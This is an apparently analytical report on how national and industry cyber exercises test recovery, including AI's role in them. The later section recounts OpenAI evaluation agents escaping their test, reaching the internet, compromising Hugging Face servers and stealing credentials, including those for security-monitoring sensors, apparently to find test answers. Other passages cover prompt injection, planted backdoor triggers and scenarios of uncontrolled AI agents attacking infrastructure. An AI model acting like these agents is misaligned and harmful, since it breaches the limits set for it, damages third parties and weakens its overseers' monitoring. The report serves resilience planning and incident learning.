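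The interviews add some detail about failed and successful repairs, though there were only seven, held about nine months after the event. One team pushed out security settings that blocked its own remote access to some machines. Another lost control of a Linux computer and got it back only because a colleague still had a session open in the background. An interviewee from the winning team said that a team of security analysts without enough people to run the systems ends up with a long list of threats and no time to fix them. The same probably holds for teams that defend AI models.

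Two features of the format make recovery easier than it would be in practice. The first and last attacks are only two days apart, so no team has to consider whether an intruder corrupted the backups a month earlier. In the power-grid environment, the organisers also reset the equipment overnight and return every component to a verified state, which they can do because they built the grid and know how it should be configured. The victim of a real attack has to work out the correct state first and then restore the equipment itself.

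### AI at Locked Shields

CCDCOE and its partners have not named an AI model, a training dataset or a store of model weights among the 2026 targets. CCDCOE says its partners helped integrate AI across key components of the exercise, and SANS Institute mentions AI-generated election scenarios, but in these cases AI helped create the exercise. As far as the public record shows, no team had to decide whether a restored model was safe to use.

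Defenders have used AI as a tool. A member of the 2024 winning team had a language model draft quick replies to the simulated users. In March 2026 Pihelgas took part in the final rehearsal for Locked Shields, which had about 6,000 attacks, according to his post on the community site of the software company Dynatrace. His research team has used the exercise to study AI agents that sort alerts, add context to them and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, several machines had the same weakness, and each agent discovered it separately at a different stage. If the agents had shared their findings, the later ones could have started from the first one's discovery.

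The only published restoration time comes from a vendor. Alias Robotics' *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026) claims that the company's AI, under human oversight, helped a team recover a fully compromised cloud environment in 14 minutes. This is plausible if the software only had to rebuild the environment from a prepared description. But the company does not explain when timing began, what the attackers had changed or how anyone checked the result. The team may therefore have had the environment running after 14 minutes without yet knowing whether they could trust it.

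Carson treats recovering and being able to "validate trust again afterward" as separate skills, and found that the teams that performed well had usually practised both. He works for a company that sells access-control software, and his article gives no figures, but acting on his observation doesn't require buying anything.

### Crossed Swords and AI agents

CCDCOE also runs Crossed Swords, a smaller exercise in which participants practise attacking as well as defending. It trains the military staff who plan cyber operations alongside the specialists who carry them out. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reported that the 2026 exercise ran in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries.

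The main novelty of Crossed Swords was the use of AI agents. Participants built, deployed and evaluated agents for cyber operations with Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders access to AI for authorised security work, according to *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (Fox and Lion, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped them. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the exercise as training in offensive operations. Participants thus used AI for attack and defence, and there is no sign that anybody attacked the agents themselves.

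The organisers emphasised human oversight, but it is unclear which decisions they reserved for people. Human oversight could mean that an officer approves targets the agent proposes or, more loosely, that an officer watches a screen while the agent acts. The difference matters for recovery because an agent that can change systems without approval can also damage them faster than anyone can step in. No results for the agents, such as success rates or how often a person had to overrule one, seem to be public.

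Dall and Hladky directed the previous year's exercise and describe it in *Exercise Crossed Swords* (2025). It included an experiment with freely available language models on a server with limited computing power. The models could consult the scenario documents and NATO's planning doctrine. Participants planned an operation first without AI and then with it. The models produced in seconds what would have taken people several hours to compile, but an expert had to judge whether the output was correct and what was missing, and people still made the decisions.

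That comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the participants had already worked through the problem once when they turned to the models, so they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes more easily. A fairer test would give half of the planners the models from the start. The time saved is also uncertain until someone accounts for the hours experts spent checking.

Crossed Swords would be a good place to rehearse the recovery of an AI agent, since participants already run agents on a closed network. Halfway through the exercise, the red team could steal an agent's access keys or insert false instructions into its documents. The players would then have to find out which of the agent's actions they could still trust, cancel its permissions and carry on without it.

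### Cyber Storm IX and dependence on the cloud

Cyber Storm, the largest American government exercise of its kind, tests organisations in their usual roles, whereas Locked Shields puts participants in charge of an unfamiliar simulated country. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), the after-action report on the April 2024 exercise, describes a three-day functional exercise with over 2,200 participants from more than 100 companies, 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states and 11 partner nations. Each edition concentrates on one part of the economy. The 2024 edition focused on food and agriculture, and 30 companies from that sector took part. CISA ran the exercise from its headquarters in Arlington, Virginia.

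The fictional attackers, a group called the NS9 Snakes, exploited cloud customers' careless software development and poor control over who can log in. Their malware could give them full administrator access to a customer's cloud environment. Some players received phishing emails, while others got the malware from a compromised website. The scenario covered cloud accounts in general rather than AI, but any company that keeps its training data and model weights with a cloud provider could lose control of them in the same way.

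The players' most useful discoveries were about their providers. Many were surprised to learn that a cloud provider can see little of what its customers run or store, and so can't tell them what an attacker touched. If a company's model is poisoned, the provider may be able to show who logged in and when, but the company has to work out for itself whether the training data changed.

CISA arranged for staff from cloud providers to answer players' questions during the exercise. They received far fewer questions than expected, mostly about locked accounts, lost data and network connections. The report offers more than one explanation. Some organisations had built their own capacity to respond and may not have needed help. Others had not yet discovered a cloud-related incident when the exercise ended. Many buy cloud services through resellers and had no direct contact at the provider. The low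 number of questions is therefore weak evidence of either competence or neglect, and CISA would have had to follow individual organisations to tell the two apart.

The findings on restoration are clearer. Most participants had not studied their service contracts closely before the exercise. Several then realised that they did not know how long it would take to regain access to a locked account, or which documents the provider would demand as proof of ownership. They also learned about the "break glass" process, an emergency way around the normal security controls. These delays are easy to leave out of a recovery plan. For example, an engineer may know that reloading a model takes 40 minutes, but not that the company must first spend a day proving that it owns the account.

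Communication also failed in basic ways. Some organisations lost their main channel during the incident and had no second one on record. Others did not know whom to contact, or depended on a single expert or decision-maker who was absent. CISA reports that participants recommended that every organisation list primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. A company that runs its chat, email and AI service on the same cloud account would do well to include at least one means of communication that does not depend on that account.

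Locked Shields tests cloud dependence less severely, despite its size. AWS, which hosted the applications the teams defended, reported no downtime during the two days of the 2026 exercise, so no team had to move a service off a failed provider.

The Cyber Storm findings are now more than two years old. CISA calls the series biennial, so a tenth exercise was due in 2026, but it is unclear whether it has taken place. Without a later report, there is no way to tell how many participants later read their contracts or set up a second channel.

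### Attacking a bank's live systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the larger or more important financial firms that authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework sets out how to do it. Specialists first study who might plausibly attack the bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers for at least 12 weeks on the bank's production systems rather than a practice network, and only a small control group inside the bank knows. Players in Locked Shields know that an attack is coming, whereas this test can reveal whether staff notice an intruder during ordinary work, on a network with forgotten accounts and real suppliers that no replica would include. The test reveals less about restoration, because the red team must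 limit the risk to real customers. The team can prove that it could have erased the payment records, but it won't erase them. The bank learns how long an intruder stayed unseen, and hence how old a clean backup might have to be, but not how long it would take to restore one. DORA requires separate tests of backup and recovery procedures.

### Comparing stated and actual recovery times

A recovery time objective is a statement of intent, and the formats differ in how far they can check it.

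| Format | What it can measure about recovery | What it usually leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Whether the players agree on an order of steps and on who decides | Whether any step works, and how long it takes |
| Functional exercise, such as Cyber Storm | Time to reach the right people and obtain approval or access | Technical repair, unless staff restore a real copy |
| Live-fire exercise, such as Locked Shields | Time to repair a service under attack | The organisation's own systems, old backups, long intrusions |
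| Threat-led penetration test | Time to detect an intruder on real systems | Recovery from actual destruction |
| Planned restoration test | Time to rebuild a real system from a real backup | Detection, and decisions under pressure |

A hypothetical bank intends to restore its fraud-detection model within four hours. In a tabletop exercise, its engineers estimate four hours because that is the figure in the plan. In a functional exercise, they call the cloud provider and learn that regaining the administrator's account would take a day. In a live-fire exercise, they start with access to the account and rebuild a similar model in 90 minutes. The last two exercises measure different parts of the same recovery, and together they suggest an interruption of at least 25 and a half hours, not counting the time needed to check the model for tampering. If the bank had run only the live-fire exercise,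 it would wrongly believe that it could easily meet its four-hour objective.

With little extra work, the organisers of Locked Shields could ask each team, before the attacks start, how long it would need to restore its five most important services, and afterwards compare the answers with the scoring software's logs. They could also add a small AI model to Berylia's systems, perhaps one that screens messages, and plant a backdoor in it. Since they would know the trigger, the scoring software could send it to the restored model every few minutes and award points only if the model handled it correctly. The owner of a real compromised model usually doesn't know the trigger, so a practice network is one of the few places to measure how often a team declares a model clean when it isn't.

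## Crisis games for governments: RAND's Day After exercises and the US Army's AI exercise

Governments use crisis games to rehearse political decisions, such as whether to disconnect a country's data centres, water controls or driverless cars. These games are tabletop exercises for senior officials or people playing their roles, whereas Locked Shields is for engineers, who can disconnect a server as soon as they distrust it. In crisis games, AI is usually the attacker or the attacker's weapon, and national infrastructure is the target. The games test who decides, and on what information, when a government has to isolate computing and essential services and later restore them. The published results include a good deal about isolation but very little about restoration.

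### The Day After method

RAND used its "Day After" method on nuclear crises before applying it to computers. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *“The Day After...” Study*, describe exercises for the US Air Force in which teams faced the use of nuclear weapons somewhere in the world and had to work out a policy response. The classic version has three steps:

1. On "the day of" the crisis, players learn that something has changed or is about to change, and advise on a response.
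2. On "the day after", they meet again later in the same crisis, following some major event, and advise again.
3. On "the day before", they return to the present and discuss what the government could do now to prevent such a crisis or limit the damage.

The return to the present is probably the most useful step for planning, because people who have just run out of options know which other options they needed.

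Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, applied the method to cyber conflict. They ran an exercise six times between January and June 1995 with senior security officials and executives from telecommunications and computing companies. In the scenario, set around 2000, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while attackers target information systems in the United States and allied countries. The players could not reliably distinguish an attack from an accident or identify who was responsible.

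The players broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it during a crisis. They preferred the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", meaning the smallest mix of systems, procedures, laws and tax incentives that would keep the country functioning under attack, but were unsure how to achieve it. The idea included having network owners prepare to rebuild their networks quickly. It is still a sensible place to start planning a recovery, because a government that has not chosen its essential services in advance will have to choose them during the outage.

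RAND's current series, Infinite Potential, is about crises that could arise during the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that often means AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, reported in October 2025 that the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, for more than 1,400 player hours. Each run takes two hours, so the average group had about 13 players. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots, in which China announces a $200 billion AGI programme and an American company claims to have already achieved AGI. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

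The short format has two turns. The players usually act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In each turn an expert briefs them, they discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared, and they recommend what the president should do. After the second turn the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first decisions. Only some runs include the full "day before" discussion. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

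Because these games need no preparation, RAND can repeat a scenario with many different groups and get a wider range of opinion than a single large exercise would provide. But the groups discuss each decision in less depth. With about an hour per turn, a group can decide that a data centre should go offline, but it will hardly get to the conditions for bringing it back. The scenario is also written in advance, as in CISA's 2024 exercise, so a good decision in the first turn does not prevent the events of the second.

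### Robot Insurgency

The scenario closest to an attack on computing infrastructure is Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on software-controlled machines: autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the equipment that runs water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, services are failing across the United States, and similar reports are arriving from other countries. The government does not know who is responsible.

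A week later in the scenario, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
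|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **14** | **13** | **12** | **11** | **50** |

About a third of the players had worked in government. Views that all four groups reached separately deserve some weight because the groups were so different. The third run, for example, had mostly junior analysts, while the fourth included eleven officials. Points raised in only one run deserve less weight. For instance, only one group noticed that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that everyone was planning to use to coordinate the response.

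In the first turn, the players considered military options against suspected states, ways to deter other countries from exploiting the confusion, and a shutdown of vulnerable machines. In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. The choice would greatly affect recovery, because engineers can reconnect an isolated data centre but have to re-equip one whose electronics have been destroyed. Re-equipping is closer to the problem at the Gulf data centres struck in 2026.

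Two groups also discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted citizens to help destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed to get out of the crisis, and neither group resolved the disagreement.

### Uncertain attribution as an obstacle to recovery

All four groups spent much of the first turn on who had attacked, because their preferred responses were incompatible.

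| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Likely effect on restoration (an inference, not a finding of the exercise) |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Military networks get the first claim on engineers and spare equipment |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | Owners can restore services as they close the known ways in |
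| An AI agent that nobody controls | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks | A clean network stays disconnected until the networks around it are clean too |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so the players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These were strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

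All of these contain the damage without restoring anything. There may be a reason for this, because isolating a data centre is safe from a security point of view whatever the explanation for the attack, while reconnecting it is safe only under some explanations. A government that waits until it is certain about the attacker could therefore isolate systems quickly and then never feel able to reconnect them.

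The players' worry about further attacks would have made this worse. They told the facilitators that not knowing what would come next would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. That probably means longer outages.

It is less clear that recovery depends on the attacker's name. An engineer mainly needs to know how the intruder got in, what changed and whether the intruder is still there. Suppose that an isolated data centre costs the country $20 million a day, that reconnecting it while the intruder is still inside would cost $500 million, and that three more days of investigation would remove the risk. Waiting costs $60 million. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the intruder is still inside, reconnecting at once has an expected cost of $100 million, so waiting is better. If a quick inspection lowers the chance to 5 per cent, the expected cost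 falls to $25 million and the data centre should reopen, even if the attacker is still unidentified.

The attacker's identity still provides useful clues. A patient state, for instance, may have been inside the network for months. Attribution can also conflict with restoration, since wiping a server to rebuild it destroys evidence. The published account of Robot Insurgency doesn't separate the question of who attacked from whether the intruder has gone. A future run could separate them by telling one group the attacker's name and another group only that a particular network is clean, then comparing when each would reconnect it.

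### What the players wanted, and what they left out

Smith and colleagues identify three capabilities that the players prioritized. The first is fast analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, which would help the government identify an attacker, judge the threat and design countermeasures. The players thought this might require a partnership with AI companies, which have most of the expertise. The second is more resilient critical infrastructure, with secure communications and backup systems. The third is a detailed response plan, written before the crisis, that covers how to find, track and shut down compromised systems.

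The players were not confident that the government could carry out such a shutdown. They did not know which machines were in use across the country, which were most at risk, or what side effects a shutdown would have. Private companies own most of the machines, and foreign companies made many of them. Some players wanted physical off-switches, because an intruder who controls a machine's software could presumably disable a software switch. Two groups worried about the security and civil-rights implications of putting switches in so many products.

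This willingness to shut systems down is a marked change from 1995, when players rejected shutdowns. An attacker that copies itself from machine to machine makes disconnection more attractive, and that may fully explain the change. But RAND also wrote the courses of action that the fictional staff presented, and its outline of the first turn already has the government considering a shutdown of digital systems, so the players may have been choosing from the options they were given.

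All four groups said that the country would need to reset critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care, to backup systems, but they did not work out how to tell whether the agents had reached the backups too. The report has nothing about restoring a model, checking its weights or reopening a data centre. The nearest item is a proposed playbook for continuing AI research and development during a cyberattack, which some players in every group wanted because they expected to need AI for defence. This conflicts with their preference for isolating every suspect data centre, which may cut off the computing that defensive AI needs. Somebody would have to decide which data centre to inspect and reopen first, and no group seems to have got that far.

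These lists record what players asked for under pressure, which is weaker than evidence that the measures would work. RAND's analysts also added some items that they thought the players' remarks implied. Smith and colleagues propose running the game again with some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, to see whether they help. For example, if players who reliably knew who the attacker was still could not agree on when to reconnect the power controls, money for attribution would not have solved their problem.

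### Ministers and a national AI champion in Europe

RAND's European branch used the same method with governments in Germany, the Netherlands and France, together with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. The results appeared on 1 July 2026 in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers.

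The scenario concerns FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model. The government has funded and publicly backed its developer, and criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. Ministers can at first put pressure on the developer, but they lose this advantage in the second turn, when a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights. Anyone can download and run the new model, and no government can recall the downloaded copies.

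The officials had no agreed threshold for a crisis, so they spent time debating whether the attacks were a national emergency or a routine problem. In a real attack, that delay would count towards the recovery time. Their first priority afterwards was to agree on such thresholds in advance.

Acting against FlowGPT was also politically awkward, since it meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the state had promoted. The ministers had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they relied on the developer's own assessment. They wanted their own technical experts and regular information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage. Their other priorities were reviews of how exposed national systems are to AI-enabled attacks, specific advice for the organisations most at risk, and international arrangements that can start working quickly.

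Shamir and colleagues present these as the participants' priorities. The published summary does not cover restoring an AI service or a data centre, although the scenario comes close to the subject. One proposal for protecting critical systems was to restrict access to the AI model. If hospitals or tax offices had come to depend on FlowGPT, the restriction would cause an outage, and the ministers would need a rule for lifting it. They would then face the evaluation problem again, because the assurance that the model was safe to switch back on would come from the same company whose judgement they had been unable to check before.

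### The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0

The US Army instead used its exercise to explore what AI could do for its own cyber defenders. It held the exercise, AI TTX 2.0 for short, at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Executives from 14 technology companies and officials from US Cyber Command and Army Cyber Command attended for half a day. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) named 12 of the companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike. The other two asked to remain anonymous.

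The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, designed and moderated the exercise. In the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027 has escalated into cyber war. The adversary uses AI to launch waves of attacks on Army networks, and each wave adapts to the defences faster than humans can respond. The Army's mix of old and new systems makes defence harder.

Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes an exercise run more like a seminar than a contest, in which each executive offered suggestions and officers then asked questions. No red team responded, so the exercise didn't test whether any suggestion would have stopped the next wave of attacks. The Army had asked for existing AI tools that could help its defenders, and several of the companies sell such tools, so they had a commercial reason to recommend them.

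The participants did not settle anything, but the Army has since made plans to try some AI tools with two cyber defence units, in pilots that could take 30 to 90 days. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said he had written down 19 points, none of them a product. The most important was that the Army must decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act without human approval. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the acceptable risk might be higher in wartime.

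The public accounts do not mention restoring AI services or data centres, but the question of autonomy affects recovery. An agent allowed to respond to attacks on its own will sometimes disconnect a sound machine. If the Army's agents disconnected 1,000 machines a day and were wrong about 2 per cent of them, staff would have to check and reconnect 20 sound machines a day, as well as deal with the damaged ones. At an hour each, the sound machines alone would take 20 hours of skilled work a day during a war. A policy on what agents may disconnect therefore needs to be paired with one on who reconnects machines and whether agents may do so too.

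The defenders' AI would also be an obvious target. Eubank told reporters that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" in working out how to defend the AI it uses. The executives discussed how to deceive an enemy's AI agents, and an enemy could presumably try the same methods on the Army's agents.

### A game in which AI software was the target

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran Red Kraken, a game that came closer to covering the recovery of AI systems. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

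According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side distributes a limited number of tokens over ten possible targets and wins a target by having three more tokens there than the other side. Five are traditional targets, such as ports and railways. The other five belong to what CSIS calls the emerging AI layer, and include prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI model reads) and software that plans logistics.

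The rules favour an attacker who can see the defence. If each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on every target, the attacker could put six on each of five targets and win all five. Play went roughly this way, with the American team spreading its defences and the agent concentrating on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for about three to five days. By the third move, the agent had turned to undefended AI logistics software, targeting the training data, the access keys and the steps at which people approve the software's plans.

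This kind of attack is hard to recover from because planners may not recognize it as an attack. If someone has altered the data behind a cargo forecast, the forecast still arrives on time, and the first sign of trouble may be a shipment of ammunition waiting at the wrong port. Planners would have to notice the pattern, find a known-good version of the model and data, and schedule cargo by hand in the meantime.

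Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding, who wrote the CSIS account, recommend that federal contracts and grants require backups that nobody can alter, records of where data came from, tested rollback of AI models, limited permissions for agents, and procedures for working manually. They do not report that the players proposed or tried any of these measures. They also don't explain how a lead of three tokens became three to five days of disruption, so that figure can't be used to estimate how fast a real port would recover. A supplier required to test its rollback would learn how long it takes, which another round of the game would not show.

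## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency had to respond to AI agents without knowing who, if anyone, controlled them. In July 2026 Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, had to do the same on a much smaller scale. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. No human directed them, and they seem to have been looking for the answers to their test. Both companies have since published a good deal about how they responded, so exercise designers can check their scenarios against a real case in which AI agents attacked AI infrastructure.

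### Two investigations of the same attack

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The timeline draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The date on which Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from a summary by the blogger Philipp Dubach.

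| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | |
| Sat 27 June | An alert fires, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | |
| Sat 4 to Mon 6 July | An internal software service fails; responders find a break-in and rebuild it | |
| Tue 7 July | Evaluations resume | |
| Wed 8 July | Agents regain internet access | |
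| Sat 11 July | | Agents enter production systems |
| Mon 13 July | | Staff cut off the agents' access |
| Thu 16 July | | Publishes its disclosure |
| Fri 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack touched its data | |
| Sun 19 July | A new alert starts an investigation | |
| Mon 20 July | Connects its agents to the intrusion | Confirms that the evidence matches |
| Tue 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |
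| Sat 25 July | Stops all training and use of the research model | |

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had come across the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in its investigation. It is unclear when Hugging Face first saw that name, or whether anyone could have made the connection on 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch.

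Published accounts disagree about several dates. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts OpenAI's first contact on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does. OpenAI gives both 19 and 20 July for the start of containment. The length of the attack depends on the starting point. Hugging Face's records of the agents' actions begin early on 9 July, which gives a little over four days, but the agents were inside its own systems only from 11 July. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that the agent was there for two and a half days before the attack. That is probably a misreading, since about 58 hours passed between the first leak from a production machine and the last recorded action.

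What Hugging Face could say on 16 July was much less than became known over the next six weeks.

| Question | Hugging Face on 16 July | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked? | Autonomous AI agents running on an unknown model | OpenAI's models (21 July) |
| What did they reach? | Several groups of internal machines, some internal datasets, several credentials | They ran code on 41 production servers, fully controlled at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories (26 August) |
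| Did they take customer data? | Assessment unfinished | No user data taken, according to Hugging Face (27 July) |
| How much needed rebuilding? | The compromised machines | About a third of the infrastructure (27 July) |

The answer on customer data may still need a qualification. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents copied some private evaluation data hosted on Hugging Face into a public dataset there. Whether that counts as user data depends on who owned it. Both companies revised their accounts as they learned more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends these revisions because dated corrections preserve what each organisation knew at the time.

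Hugging Face had closed the entry route and rebuilt the compromised machines before it knew who had attacked. This supports the suspicion in Robot Insurgency that recovery depends less on identifying the attacker than the players assumed. Identifying the attacker also mattered because only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and they were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

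### Repairing the platform

Hugging Face first fixed the flaws in its dataset-processing system that had let the agents in. Otherwise, the agents could have used the same flaws to get back into a rebuilt machine. A malicious dataset had given the agents access to the machines that processed it, unlike the poisoned dataset in CISA's 2024 scenario, which spoiled a model.

However, closing a known route does not guarantee that intruders won't find another. OpenAI blocked the route it knew about when it rebuilt its own software service on 6 July, but two days later the agents were using a different one. OpenAI had also restarted the evaluations that were causing the break-ins.

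Responders then had to remove the agents' footholds and rebuild the compromised machines. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the main outside review, wrote for SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images (standard copies of a machine's software). The agents had scattered code from their test across the servers, and responders could not tell it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, responders rebuilt any system they had doubts about.

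Rebuilding the machines was expensive but probably right. Suppose that an attacker has left hidden code on ten machines and that inspecting each one finds the code 95 per cent of the time. The chance of missing it on at least one machine is then about 40 per cent. Rebuilding all the doubtful machines avoids this risk if the images are sound and nothing irreplaceable is stored on the machines. The Cloud Security Alliance's outside review, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), counts "immutable infrastructure" (servers that staff replace from an image instead of repairing in place) among the measures that worked. A company that had patched its servers by hand for years would have found it much harder to rebuild a third of them.

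Rebuilding systems does not stop attackers from using stolen passwords and access keys. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the agents had accessed and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens. The wider replacement makes sense because investigators can identify only the thefts that left a trace.

OpenAI's experience shows the risk of replacing only some credentials. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents at OpenAI also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The sensor credentials should be among the first replaced, because an intruder who can tamper with the sensors may be able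 to hide their other activity.

Hugging Face also checked whether the agents had altered anything it distributes. The check mattered because a tampered package would have turned the intrusion into a supply-chain attack on its users. Hugging Face verified that its published packages and the images its servers start from were clean, and it found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or the small applications that users host there. The second finding is less certain because it depends on how complete the records and the search were.

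The last repair was to the alerting system, so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Alerts that nobody treated as urgent

Hugging Face's promise about alerts suggests that serious signals had not always reached someone quickly, although the company has not said when its first alert fired or how long that alert went unanswered. Lee writes that the early probing produced low-confidence events, each below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face detected the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security alerts linked several of them.

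Any delay in responding over the weekend was harmful because the agents were most active then. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44 per cent of the agents' recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 July and another 22 per cent on the Sunday. The agents went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. If a company reads its alerts only during office hours, an alert that arrives at six on Friday evening goes unread for 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning.

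Staff at OpenAI saw the warnings, even at weekends, and decided that they could wait. OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS, a research firm for security managers, quotes the sentence with "should" instead of "could", which would be a stronger admission. In late May, more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July break-in did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI has not explained why the information did not reach them.

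On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were leaving each other messages and moving through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. That advice is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because a test in which models attack software sets off security alarms when it is working properly, and staff get used to explaining them away. But the agents were attacking systems outside the test, and the responders had enough information to ask why.

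Within a little over a day of the outage of 4 July, staff had taken the broken service offline, preserved its storage for investigation, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online. They also reported the flaw to the software's developer. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but the agents compromised the service again within days. Most exercises would still have rated the response well, and one that timed the recovery would have recorded it as fast.

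Somebody at OpenAI had discovered the unauthorised behaviour by late May, but OpenAI did not stop the evaluation until about eight weeks later. Dwell time, the usual measure, would not capture much of this failure. An exercise should therefore measure the time from when someone first notices a problem to when someone with authority first acts on it.

Outside experts have harshly criticized OpenAI's response. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security consultant Jake Williams calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not add monitoring once it knew that agents were exploiting the service. Jessica Hebenstreit, another consultant, objects that OpenAI tells other defenders to learn from the incident without saying what they should do. Williams's criticism seems fair for the period after 5 July, when responders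 had found administrator-level access that no test had called for. It is less clear that the on-call staff were negligent in June.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most concrete change is to how it handles alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have had to justify continuing the evaluation on 27 June, which went on because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

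The rule will take time away from research. If a company gets ten severe alerts a week, nine are false, and each pause lasts two hours, it loses 18 hours a week to false alarms. Staff under pressure to finish a training run may start declaring alerts false on little evidence, so someone should also check the ones they dismiss.

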